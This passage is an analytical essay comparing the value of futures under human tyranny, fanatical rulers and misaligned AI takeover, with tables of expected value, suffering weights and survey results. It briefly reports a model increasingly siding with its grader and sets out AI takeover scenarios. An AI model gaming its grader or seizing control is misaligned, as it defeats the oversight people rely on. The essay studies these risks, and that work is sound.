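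Davidson's confidence in AIs also depends on how developers train them. He warned that future models might learn mostly from automated tasks, which reward productivity. This could instil an urge to make progress every minute, a dislike of falling behind schedule and an aversion to anything a task doesn't strictly require. An AI with those drives might waste most of the universe, though he expects it to retain some kindness and still create a lot of value. Developers have since moved a long way towards this kind of training. The experiments with OpenAI's o3 showed one result, as the model increasingly sided with its grader. This weakens the argument based on how pleasant models seemed in early 2025. Davidson suggests training even coding models in simulated companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers and sometimes earn rewards for treating them well.

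The AI's values might also be alien. Davidson doubts this, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AIs learn. A reader objected that networks often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended, as when a network trained to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. The goals of more complex systems might be much harder for people to recognise. Even if an AI has concepts that we understand, it can still care about the wrong ones, and Davidson's argument gives more reason to expect understandable concepts than to expect the AI to care about the right ones.

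These objections mostly give reason to think that a future controlled by an AI would be worthless, but little reason to think it would be cruel. A human ruler is more likely than an AI to preserve something good, but also more likely to want someone to suffer.

### Sadists and fanatics

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on people with extreme levels of manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Hitler had a film made of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him, and his minister Albert Speer said Hitler watched it repeatedly. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, and Mao took pleasure in watching it. People like this may also be more likely to become leaders, because narcissists and manipulators often crave power and may be good at getting it. The most dangerous ones control their impulses and hide these traits,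 so psychologists rarely study them.

Althaus and Baumann caution that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that war, unrest or ideology may explain more of that harm than personality does. But they think a ruler's character would matter more in a lasting dictatorship with advanced AI. Nobody would be left to restrain a sadistic ruler, who could create suffering on an unprecedented scale.

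A ruler may want people to suffer without enjoying it. *David Althaus's Shortform* contrasts sadists with fanatics, who may believe that their enemies deserve to suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanatics by three traits: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. By its count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Someone who only wants to conquer the world has no reason to keep hurting people after winning, but a fanatic may think that justice requires it.

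The same work reports a survey of 1,084 people about eternal punishment. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, between 11 and 14 percent of respondents said that we should create hell if it didn't exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. Between 19 and 25 percent gave all three answers in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The survey averaged fewer than 200 people per country, and agreeing with a statement is far easier than ordering the torture. Many might change their minds if they saw it. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a human ruler would reject the idea.

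The worst futures could come from AIs that work as intended, because an AI that did exactly what a fanatic wanted would be aligned with the fanatic. Better alignment would not help in that case, and reflection might not help either if the fanatic endorsed the same values after careful thought.

Fanatics currently have little power. The three authoritarian states most clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, produce about 0.5 percent of the world's output. Dogmatism also tends to produce bad science and strategy, and people who see everyone else as evil struggle to find allies. But a coup in a leading AI country could bypass all these weaknesses, and fanatics have often come to power by force. They could also do enormous harm without ruling everyone. If space is much easier to defend than to attack, a fanatical regime might hold 1 percent of the reachable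 universe forever because nobody else could stop it or would think the attempt worthwhile.

### A cruel Earth, a mediocre cosmos and paperclips

To place these regimes on the common scale, let the best feasible future contain 10^34 years of life and have a value of 1. If a year of misery is as bad as a year in that future is good, and value is linear, then

value = years of life × average quality / 10^34

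where quality runs from −1 to 1. First, suppose that a cruel regime never leaves Earth and keeps ten billion people in misery for a billion years, with nothing afterwards. A second, mediocre regime uses the whole cosmic endowment, but each year of life is only a hundredth as good as it could have been. The third future is the paperclip maximiser's. The table adds three variations.

| Future | Years of life | Average quality | Value |
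|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel regime on Earth for 1,000 years, then full recovery | almost 10^34 | almost 1 | 0.9999998 |
| **Mediocre regime everywhere** | 10^34 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Paperclip maximiser** | 0 | none | 0 |
| **Cruel regime on Earth for a billion years** | 10^19 | −1 | −10^−15 |
| Mediocre regime everywhere that torments 1 percent of its subjects | 10^34 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| Cruel regime everywhere | 10^34 | −1 | −1 |

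The mediocre regime is the best of the three, paperclips are second and the cruel Earth is the worst. A regime's value is positive or negative depending on how it treats its subjects, and its distance from zero depends on its extent, its duration and how much of its resources support conscious life. The cruel regime on Earth would be one of the most horrible things imaginable, with more than three million times as many years of misery as humans have lived so far, but it is so small that it is barely distinguishable from paperclips on this scale.

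How long a tyranny lasts matters mainly because of what can come afterwards. A thousand years of tyranny would make only about one five-millionth of the reachable universe inaccessible, so a civilisation that recovered could still achieve almost everything. Caplan's 5 percent estimate therefore includes some regimes that would do terrible harm without being existential catastrophes.

In the fifth row, 99 percent of the subjects have the same mediocre lives as in the second, and the rest live in torment. The average quality is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 1, or −0.0001, so paperclips would be slightly better. A regime could therefore look tolerable to nearly everyone in it and still be worse than an empty universe. The respondents counted in the survey would condemn at least 1 percent of humanity, the same share that lives in torment here.

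The cruel Earth could also rank higher if it left the rest of space to others. If aliens eventually used 10 percent of humanity's share half as well as humans could, they would add 0.05, more than the mediocre regime achieves.

If value levels off, the three main futures keep the same order but the distances between them change. With the tanh curve, and a common-sense utopia as the unit of welfare, the mediocre cosmic regime scores almost 1. The cruel Earth scores about −0.1 if its ten billion people suffer as intensely and for as long as a utopia's hundred billion would flourish. Someone who thinks value levels off therefore has much more reason to fear a tyranny that never leaves the planet than someone who doesn't.

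Neither kind of ruler is therefore always worse. Suppose that most human rulers would leave a future worth 0.1, a cruel one −1 and a paperclip maximiser 0. Human takeover would then be worse on average than takeover by the paperclip maximiser if more than one human ruler in 11 were cruel. But if the cruel rulers tormented only 1 percent of their subjects and left everyone else's lives as good as under most rulers, their futures would be worth about 0.09, and any human ruler would be better than the paperclip maximiser.

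## Does suffering count for more than lost happiness?

A cruel ruler who torments 1 percent of the population and gives everyone else a decent life leaves a future worth about 0.09. But that figure treats a year of torment as exactly as bad as a year in the best feasible future is good. If torment counts ten times as much, the value becomes 0.099 − 0.1, or −0.001, and a universe of paperclips would be slightly better. What changed is the suffering weight, k, the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. A future with H units of happiness and S units of suffering has the value

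V = H − k × S

Max Daniel's mixed universe, a quarter of it full of suffering and the rest full of happiness, has a value of 0.75 − 0.25k, so it is better than an empty universe if k is below 3 and worse if k is above 3. The Foundational Research Institute, which published Daniel's talk, thinks preventing the suffering in such a universe would be valuable on all plausible moral views. Those views differ on how important this is compared with securing the happiness.

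### Four positions

On a symmetric view, k is 1. Traditional utilitarians, who want the largest possible total of happiness minus suffering, hold this view, and most of the calculations so far are based on it.

Others think enough happiness can make up for any suffering, but set k above 1. The philosopher Christian Munthe, for example, gives harms extra weight when judging which risks people may responsibly impose. Such a view doesn't determine k, which could be 2 or 2,000.

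On lexical views, no amount of happiness can make up for at least some kinds of suffering, so no finite k is high enough. The strictest version covers any pain, however slight, while threshold versions cover only extreme suffering. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding holds that we should put people's interest in avoiding extreme suffering above everything else. Knutsson and Vinding find a similar priority in some of the main strands of Buddhist ethics, including the work of Shantideva, who wrote in the eighth century that we should "dispel the pains of all".

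The fourth position is the procreation asymmetry, which holds that it is bad to create a miserable person but not good to create a happy one. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. David Benatar and Christoph Fehige have defended asymmetries of this kind.

The table applies each position to three futures, assuming that the suffering is extreme.

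| Position | Empty universe | Mixed universe | Universe of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry (k = 1) | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Higher finite weight (here k = 10) | 0 | −1.75 | −10 |
| Lexical threshold | 0 | Below 0, however happy the rest is | Far below 0 |
| Procreation asymmetry | 0 | −0.25 | −1 |

The universe of suffering ranks last on every view. The mixed universe is better than an empty one only on the symmetric view or if suffering gets a weight below 3. The view in the last row gives happy lives no value. On a milder version of the asymmetry, happy lives can make up for miserable ones but can't raise a future above zero, so the mixed universe would score 0.

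The positions also differ on what humanity loses if a paperclip maximiser takes over. If the universe would otherwise have been wholly happy, the loss is enormous on every view except the procreation asymmetry, on which the only loss is to people already alive. On a lexical threshold view, the paperclip outcome is better than a universe containing even a little torture.

A moderate weight makes much less difference. If an indifferent AI's workers and simulations suffered for one billionth of the available years, the future would be worth minus one billionth if k is 1 and minus ten billionths if k is 10. Both are tiny compared with the happy future that humanity lost.

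### Is pain deeper than pleasure?

Someone who thinks that torture is worse than any pleasure is good could mean two different things. They might mean that the worst experiences are more intense than the best ones, which is a claim about minds. Or they might mean that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness, which is a moral claim. Suppose that the energy of one star can support at most B units of happiness or P units of suffering. The number of stars full of bliss needed to make up for one star full of torment is

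k × P / B

It would take 100 stars of bliss to outweigh one star of torment if a star can support a hundred times as much suffering as happiness and equal amounts count equally. It would also take 100 if a star can support equal amounts of both but suffering counts a hundred times as much. So someone who refuses to accept one star of torment for the sake of 50 stars of bliss could believe either. In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Tomasik defends the view that suffering has more moral weight, but rejects the idea that extreme suffering is by nature stronger than extreme happiness.

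Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, treated the ratio P / B as a question about future engineering. He imagined hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy (hedonium) and hardware that does the same for pain (dolorium). He saw no reason to think either would be more efficient, so he expected them to be equally efficient. If he is right and k is 1, the best and worst feasible futures are equally far from zero on a linear scale.

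That is hard to reconcile with ordinary life, in which misery seems much easier to produce than lasting joy. Christiano suggested an explanation in 2020. When a developer trains an AI with rewards that are sometimes wrong, a reward that is too low usually does little damage, because the AI just avoids something harmless. But if a reward is too high, the AI seeks out the mistake and exploits it repeatedly. The same problem arises in evolution, because an animal that found a way to feel wonderful without surviving or reproducing would leave few descendants. Over time, animals evolved boredom and a dislike of meaningless pleasure, which prevent this. There was much less selection pressure to limit suffering, because animals try to avoid it anyway. Christiano concluded that creating wonderful lives is difficult but probably possible for a civilisation that can find solutions that evolution did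 not.

The same history suggests that minds like ours have a greater capacity for pain than for pleasure. Once a pain is strong enough to make an animal do everything it can to escape, natural selection does little to keep it from being even stronger. Pain may have a biological limit, since a brain can process only so much, but that limit could be further from neutral than our greatest joy. Copies of human brains would inherit this imbalance, while minds designed from scratch might not. The ratio could therefore be much worse in a fanatic's hell for human minds than in a universe of hedonium and dolorium.

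It is also unclear what the ratio measures. Knutsson (2017) compares Shulman's question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody could answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each. In *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, Shriver uses neuroscience to argue that pleasure and pain are not two ends of a single scale. One proposal is to count the smallest differences a mind can notice, but Knutsson suspects that a machine built to maximise those might not suffer very severely.

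Knutsson also points out that dolorium might be easier to design than hedonium, even if the finished hardware were equally efficient. The hardware might produce a given amount of pain as a vast number of mild pains instead of a few terrible ones. A utilitarian would care only about the total, but on a lexical threshold view, no amount of happiness could make up for the terrible pains, though enough could make up for the mild ones.

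A more radical possibility is that B is zero because nothing is better than perfect contentment. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* considers a theory on which we mainly act to satisfy bothersome needs, and compares it with the Epicurean idea that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If that is right, an empty universe is as good as a universe of perfectly contented people. But it is hard to believe that someone who is already comfortable gains nothing from hearing a wonderful piece of music.

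### Why suffering might come first

Tomasik's main example is necklacing, in which a mob burns someone alive with a tyre around their neck. On the symmetric view, enough pleasant afternoons for other people would make up for such a death. Tomasik feels strongly that no amount of happiness could make up for it.

Ursula K. Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas appears to support him. The citizens live in joy, but only as long as one child sits starving and terrified in a locked room. Many readers sympathise with the few citizens who walk away. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, thinks these readers mainly object to how the city treats the child. To test this, he changes the story so that the child lives in a distant country and the city doesn't depend on the child's misery, although rescuing the child would somehow destroy the city. He no longer has the same reaction, but the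 philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld says that such a change doesn't alter his reaction to a similar story.

Another argument is about consent. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025), a driver rushes a badly injured person to hospital and slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. This seems right if it saves the passenger from chronic pain, but it would be wrong to drive that way just to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls a benefit "pure" if it doesn't reduce anything bad, and the happiness of a newly created person may be an example. If so, filling the galaxies with life would expose some future people to a risk of extreme suffering for the pure benefit of others, and the victims could not have agreed to it.

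This is a strong reason to be careful about creating huge populations, but it doesn't determine the value of k, because the scale here ranks only outcomes and a wrong act can have a good outcome. The reckless driver, for example, acts wrongly even if nobody gets hurt and the passenger enjoys the ride.

One argument about outcomes is that nobody is deprived in an empty universe. *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating* (2013) sets out Benatar's version, in which pain is bad and worse than its absence, while pleasure is good but no better than its absence if the person who would have felt it never exists. *Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities* starts instead from the idea that an interest gives us a reason to satisfy it but no reason to create it. On this view, we do no good by creating a desire and then fulfilling it.

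If this is right, the 10^34 years of life that a paperclip maximiser prevents are no loss, because the people who would have lived them never exist to be deprived. But nobody in an empty universe enjoys the absence of pain either. If that absence can be good without benefiting anyone, we need another reason not to call the absence of joy bad. The argument about interests gives one, because a miserable person would have a frustrated interest and a person who never exists has none. Someone who finds it obvious that a universe of wonderful lives is better than a lifeless one will reject the premise about interests.

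Someone who thinks it is good to create happy people could still give priority to suffering. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* points out that it is a separate question whether the happiness of those people can make up for other people's extreme suffering.

### From modest premises to an extreme conclusion

Mogensen shows that a lexical threshold view follows from assumptions that don't look extreme. He assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. He then adds two moral premises:

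1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
2. Adding good lives to a population makes it worse if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if those lives are only slightly bad.

Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad lives. Ten billion tortured lives would then be no worse than ten billion times a million slightly bad ones, which contradicts premise 1. The same argument works for any other number, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By premise 2, for any population of wonderful lives, there is some number of slightly bad lives that would make adding both groups worse than adding neither. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so adding it along with the wonderful lives would also be worse than adding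 neither, however many wonderful lives there are.

Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion. Giving up the assumption that all populations are comparable helps only a little, because some number of tortured lives would still be impossible to make up for. If that number is ten billion and the future holds 10^28 people (an estimate Mogensen cites), one tortured life in every billion billion would make the future worse than extinction.

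Traditional utilitarians reject premise 1. They accept that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony, a conclusion many people find repugnant.

One can also reject premise 2 by scoring each life with two numbers, one for deeply important things, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for minor pleasures and pains. The second number matters only when the totals for the first are equal. If a tortured life scores (−5, 0) and an excellent one (1, 0), six excellent lives more than make up for the tortured one. A slightly bad life scores (0, −1), so even arbitrarily many slightly bad lives can't cancel one excellent life.

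The second option is attractive when we consider what an AI might create. Mogensen uses it to suggest that billions of farm chickens, if their lives are only slightly bad, need not outweigh the best human lives. If the lives of suffering subroutines are at worst slightly bad, even an enormous number of them wouldn't outweigh a civilisation of flourishing people. Torture would still count heavily, but its weight would be finite.

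### Ord's objections

*Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (Ord, 2013) argues against every view on which suffering counts for more than happiness. If happiness doesn't count at all, it makes no difference whether a joyful utopia with no suffering declines into a dull but painless life of muzak and potatoes. If happiness counts but can never make up for any pain, we should ruin the utopia to stop one inhabitant from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn, even though that person would lose almost everything too.

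Threshold views avoid the rose thorn problem, but Ord argues that they need a sharp boundary. Pains could be arranged in a series from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If there are 100 steps and no pain is more than ten times as bad as the one below it, agony is at most 10^100 times as bad as a pinprick. That number is enormous but finite, so enough happiness could make up for the agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of a threshold must say that at some step a barely noticeable increase makes pain infinitely worse.

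*Against negative utilitarianism* uses the example of boiling water, cooled a little at a time until it is only uncomfortable, to illustrate the difficulty. It also reports a reply from Knutsson, who thinks Ord may have overlooked views on which each additional unit of happiness adds less value than the one before. If the value of happiness levels off at 1, no amount of it can make up for suffering worth −2, and no step between neighbouring pains has to be infinite. Such a view has the same drawback as the earlier combination of a ceiling and no floor, which is that extinction can seem better than survival even when a good future is almost certain.

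Ord argues against finite weights by asking what a unit of suffering is. If we define units by moral importance, a unit of suffering counts as much as a unit of happiness by definition, so the weight k is 1. If we define them by how much they contribute to a person's well-being, a k above 1 can make a change count as bad even though it leaves everyone better off. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. With k at 3, the change is worth 10 − 15, or −5.

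A defender of extra weight can avoid this problem by applying it to whole lives. Each person's happiness and suffering would count equally within their own life, and only lives that were bad overall would get extra weight. A trade that made everyone's life better would then count as an improvement, but a happy majority would still need to be larger than under equal weighting to make up for a miserable minority. Mogensen's argument also concerns whole lives. The whole-life version matters most in comparing takeovers, because the people in torment and the people who flourish would usually be different people.

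### Would it be good to destroy the world?

The best-known objection to giving suffering priority is that it implies killing everyone would be right. Someone who only wants to minimise suffering should painlessly destroy the world if they can, since nobody would then suffer again. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection in 1955 against his own view that good things cannot make up for some evils, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958.

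BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument* replies that nobody could devise or carry out such a plan without causing distress. That may be true, but it is a weak defence, because the distress could be tiny compared with the suffering that extinction would prevent.

A better reply, which Knutsson (2019) gives in *The world destruction argument*, is that traditional utilitarians face the same problem. Suppose the world is a paradise with no suffering, and someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings with slightly higher total well-being. Traditional utilitarianism makes the killing right, while someone who cares only about suffering has no reason to do it. Knutsson quotes the utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who hopes that happier beings will one day take our place and pictures a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot. Tännsjö may have a peaceful replacement in mind, but on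 a purely utilitarian view a violent takeover by the same robots would also be right if it produced the most happiness.

So the prospect of killing everyone is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. But Knutsson sets aside the general objection that negative utilitarians give suffering too much weight. Strict lexical views rank an empty universe above a paradise where somebody occasionally stubs a toe, and that is hard to accept even if nobody has to die for the universe to be empty.

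A threshold view can avoid ranking extinction above almost every real future if it sets the threshold extremely high. Mogensen suggests that it could be set at a life so terrible that we can't be confident anyone will ever live it. This is less reassuring if the future might contain an AI whose goal is to find the worst possible experience.

### What do ordinary people think?

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, came close to measuring k directly. They asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some with constant feelings like falling in love and the rest with constant feelings like being tortured. The participants then said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. The average answer was about 76 percent, which implies

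k = 0.76 / 0.24 ≈ 3.2

A second group was asked what share of the time everyone in such a world would need to be happy, and gave almost the same answer. By this standard, Daniel's mixed universe is not quite worth having.

But torture may be more intense than falling in love. In a later experiment, Caviola and colleagues used mild good and bad feelings and told participants that anyone who had an hour of each would find the whole experience exactly neutral. The average answer fell to 62 percent, so k is about 1.6. The most common answer was 51 percent, and 37 percent of participants answered 50 or 51. A large group therefore weighs happiness and suffering about equally, and the average is higher because the others ask for more happiness.

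In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, the evaluator Bruers warns that the wording may have biased the answers and suggests reversing the question. People also have little reason to answer below 50, so careless answers probably raise the average.

Another experiment gives more reason for doubt. Participants saw a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable). Different groups judged worlds with different levels of happiness and suffering. The last column shows the k that would make each average answer the break-even point if the scale is taken literally.

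| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | 72% | 2.6 |
| +1 | −1 | 65% | 1.8 |
| +1 | −100 | 82% | 0.05 |
| +100 | −1 | 62% | 160 |

In the last row, someone with a symmetric view would need only about 1 percent of people to be happy, because each happy person's bliss is a hundred times as strong as each unhappy person's discomfort. The participants wanted 62 percent. They adjusted for intensity, but far too little for any fixed weight to explain their answers, and they seem mostly to have compared the numbers of happy and unhappy people. So 3.2 and 1.6 are specific to the questions participants were asked, and it would be a mistake to apply either number to a universe of digital minds.

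People are also less attached to the procreation asymmetry than philosophers often suppose. When Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million neutral lives, participants rated adding a blissful person about as good as adding a miserable one was bad. In an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, only 15 percent of participants thought a couple deciding whether to have a child should consider the child's possible suffering but not its possible happiness. Nearly 75 percent thought both were relevant.

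Judgements about actions can be much more extreme. In a pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, 14 people considered whether to press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it, and all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would change their mind. They may have been refusing to hurt someone rather than judging the outcome, and the same may be true of readers of the Omelas story.

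Studies of extinction suggest that many people care about lost future lives. Schubert and colleagues asked people whether going from near-extinction to extinction was a bigger loss than going from no catastrophe to near-extinction. In their British sample, the share who thought so rose from 23 to 47 percent when the catastrophe prevented people from having children instead of killing them. Among Americans, the rise was smaller, from 19 to 29 percent, and could have been due to chance. In a separate American survey, people who expected a better future also tended to think extinction was worse.

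These participants may not have been thinking mainly about happiness. The description of the utopian future also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. When Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, the most popular reasons were the loss of human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. A civilisation of blissful machines might replace the lost happiness without satisfying anyone who wanted human progress to continue.

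Philosophers often rely on claims about what people find intuitive. Surveys are good evidence about such claims, but much weaker evidence about which view is correct. In a discussion of *The psychology of population ethics*, a commenter notes that the public's answers appear inconsistent. Participants gave suffering extra weight in some experiments but thought it slightly good to create a person with an exactly neutral life. They also preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average happiness, though this preference weakened when they reflected.

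The results are therefore a poor basis for sweeping conclusions. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the surveyed asymmetry to how people around the world rate their lives and gets a negative total for humanity. That result depends on k and on which rating we treat as neutral. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues that the public's views support a focus on preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. A weight of 3 matters if nearly a third of a population is miserable, but it makes little difference if one person in a billion is.

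### What if we are not sure?

Someone who is unsure of k might simply average the possibilities. Suppose they are 90 percent confident that k is 1 and 10 percent confident that it is 1,000. If a unit of happiness is worth 1 on both views, the average weight is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9

and the mixed universe is worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 100.9, or about −24.5. The view they think is probably wrong has decided the answer.

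But we could instead hold suffering fixed. A unit of suffering is then worth −1 on both views, and the second view treats happiness as worth only a thousandth as much. The average value of a unit of happiness is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.9001

and the mixed universe is worth 0.9001 × 0.75 − 0.25, or about +0.43. The person's beliefs haven't changed, yet the same universe has gone from much worse than nothing to fairly good. Nothing in either moral view determines whether suffering matters a thousand times as much as we thought or happiness a thousandth as much.

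This problem is most severe for lexical views, which dominate the average if we fix the value of happiness but barely change it if we fix the value of extreme suffering. If happiness has a fixed value, even a one in a million chance that torture is infinitely bad makes the average weight of torture infinite, and any future that contains torture is worse than an empty one. If extreme suffering has a fixed value, the lexical view treats happiness as worth nothing by comparison, so a one in a million chance that the view is correct reduces the average value of happiness by only a millionth.

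A vote among the views avoids this by giving each one influence in proportion to its probability. With 90 percent confidence in symmetry, the mixed universe would always beat the empty one. But under a simple majority, how much is at stake for the minority wouldn't count, even when the majority could prevent torture by giving up almost nothing. Bargaining between the views would take those stakes into account. One bargain would be to give up 1 percent of the possible happiness in a future to remove all its extreme suffering. On a symmetric view, that would be an improvement if more than 1 percent of the universe would otherwise be in torment. It would also be an improvement on a lexical view, because the remaining happiness would no longer come with suffering that it couldn't make up for.

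## How likely are futures worse than extinction, and when should they guide decisions?

Whether that bargain is worth making depends partly on how likely the extreme suffering is. Nobody has data on that, so every published probability is a judgement, and the people who offer them are often answering different questions.

### What people have guessed

Soares gave each of the seven bins a probability in four scenarios: humans align a superintelligence with what they would ideally want, humans never build one, a random alien species takes control, or a misaligned AI does. He called the numbers very rough and unstable. For misaligned AI, he was highly confident of an "unconscious meh", a nearly worthless universe with little or no experience, and he gave even a weak dystopia only a small chance. He put a strong dystopia below 0.5 percent in all four scenarios. These figures rest largely on his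 view that few superintelligences would be conscious or want to create conscious minds.

One reader was surprised by this confidence and gave misaligned AI a 60 percent chance of producing an unconscious meh, a 10 percent chance of a conscious one and a 30 percent chance of a weak dystopia. Without deferring to others, the reader would have split the probability about evenly between the unconscious meh and the weak dystopia. The reader's main reason was that developers train AIs on goals that mean something to people but aren't what people really value, such as predicting what humans will do. An AI that pursued such a goal to the extreme might fill space with distorted versions of human minds.

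The reply was that far more arrangements of unconscious matter than of conscious minds would be related to what an AI learns by predicting people. That is true, but it settles the question only if training is about equally likely to pick any of those arrangements. Language models pick up human characters, including cruel ones, much more readily than counting arrangements would suggest. Still, imitating a character in text is very different from wanting to build conscious minds, so 30 percent looks high.

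Writers on s-risks tend to discuss risk factors rather than probabilities. Knutsson lists advanced technology, large-scale space colonisation, conflict, malevolent people and a lack of effort to prevent s-risks. Tomasik guesses that there is a 70 percent chance that space colonisation would increase total suffering. This isn't an estimate of the chance that the future would be worse than extinction, because total suffering could also increase in a future that was good on balance.

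In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 percent of what it might be. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Moorhouse, he later raised his estimate to close to 10 percent and then settled on 5 to 10 percent. Because this is an average, many of the possible futures it covers could still be terrible.

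That estimate depends on whether people will aim for a very good future. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will come to share the same moral goal. People now agree on goods such as health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. With enough technology, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences would want to create very different lives. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think a mostly great future is most likely to come about through trade and compromise between groups with different values.

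### A sum that a small number can reverse

We can't simply combine the estimates because they measure different things. An invented example shows what a full estimate would have to contain. Suppose an AI has taken over and the possible results are as follows.

| Result | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| A modestly good machine civilisation | 10% | +0.05 | +0.005 |
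| A fairly bad future | 0.9% | −0.1 | −0.0009 |
| Suffering nearly everywhere | 0.1% | −1 | −0.001 |

The total is +0.0031, so this takeover is very slightly better than an empty universe. If the good future contains only happiness and the two bad ones contain only suffering, the expected value with a suffering weight of k is

0.005 − 0.0019 × k

At a weight of 10, the total is −0.014. The sign changes at a weight of about 2.6. Two of Caviola and colleagues' surveys imply weights of 3.2 and 1.6, which fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so they wouldn't settle whether the total is positive or negative even if it made sense to apply them here.

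The next table changes only the chance of suffering nearly everywhere, and takes the difference out of the 89 percent.

| Chance of suffering nearly everywhere | Expected value at weight 1 | Expected value at weight 10 | Weight at which the sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.0041 | −0.004 | 5.6 |
| 0.01% | +0.0040 | −0.005 | 5.0 |
| 0.1% | +0.0031 | −0.014 | 2.6 |
| 0.4% | +0.0001 | −0.044 | 1.0 |
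| 1% | −0.0059 | −0.104 | 0.5 |

At a weight of 1, a 0.41 percent chance is enough to make the takeover worse than extinction. Soares's estimate of "below 0.5 percent" therefore doesn't settle whether the takeover in this example is better or worse than extinction, although it sounds like a dismissal of the possibility.

The same uncertainty matters much less for deciding whether to prevent the takeover. If human control would lead to a future worth 0.075, the middle of MacAskill's range, preventing a takeover gains 0.072 when the chance of the worst result is 0.1 percent, and 0.081 when it is 1 percent. That tenfold increase in probability raises the gain by only about an eighth. At a weight of 10, however, the same increase roughly doubles the gain, from 0.089 to 0.179.

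### Telling 0.1 percent from 0.4 percent

We can check a weather forecaster's one-in-a-thousand predictions by collecting several thousand of them, but we can't do this for takeovers because there might never be a second one. A reader made a related complaint about Soares's 90 percent confidence that conscious superintelligences would be rare. Being 90 percent confident means expecting to be wrong about only one such claim in ten, yet we can't measure consciousness and haven't observed the AIs in question. If 90 percent is hard to justify, a distinction between 0.1 and 0.4 percent is much harder to justify.

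Doubt about our reasoning doesn't make a small probability safe to ignore. It often makes the probability larger. Suppose that an argument puts the chance of a strong dystopia at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and that the true chance would then be 10 percent. The overall chance is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

or a thousand times what the argument implied.

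The example includes an extreme outcome only on the bad side, but the same doubt applies to good outcomes, so an estimate that includes one extreme should include the other. If there is also a 0.1 percent chance that a misaligned AI builds a nearly perfect future worth +1, that chance cancels the worst case at a weight of 1 but offsets only a tenth of it at a weight of 10. There is some reason to think the good extreme is more likely, because developers are trying to instil good values, and a future of near-universal torment would probably require an unusual error, a successful threat or a cruel person.

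We could avoid such calculations by ignoring every probability below some threshold, such as 0.05 percent. But then the answer depends on how we describe the danger. We would count a 0.1 percent chance of a universe of torment, but ignore it if we split it into ten kinds of torment with a 0.01 percent chance each.

Without a threshold, a far smaller probability can still determine the decision. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, the worst feasible future is worth −10,000. If that value replaces −1 in the example, a one-in-2.4-million chance of such a future is enough to offset everything else. No evidence about AI could show whether the actual chance is above or below that.

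A 0.1 percent chance is high enough to take seriously, since engineers guard against much rarer failures. There are also known ways the worst futures could happen. OpenAI once reversed the sign of a reward by accident, and people who enjoy torture have ruled large countries. So it is reasonable to spend effort on making these futures less likely. It is much less reasonable to conclude that extinction would be better or worse than takeover when the answer depends on small differences in a guessed probability.

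Most practical choices don't require that conclusion anyway. They depend on how far an action changes the probabilities. Suppose that the risk of takeover is 20 percent, and that we can afford one of two projects. The first lowers that risk by one percentage point. The second leaves it alone but halves the 0.1 percent chance that a takeover leads to suffering nearly everywhere. If human control is worth 0.075 and involves no suffering, the gains are:

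- **Weight 1:** 0.0007 from the first project and 0.0001 from the second.
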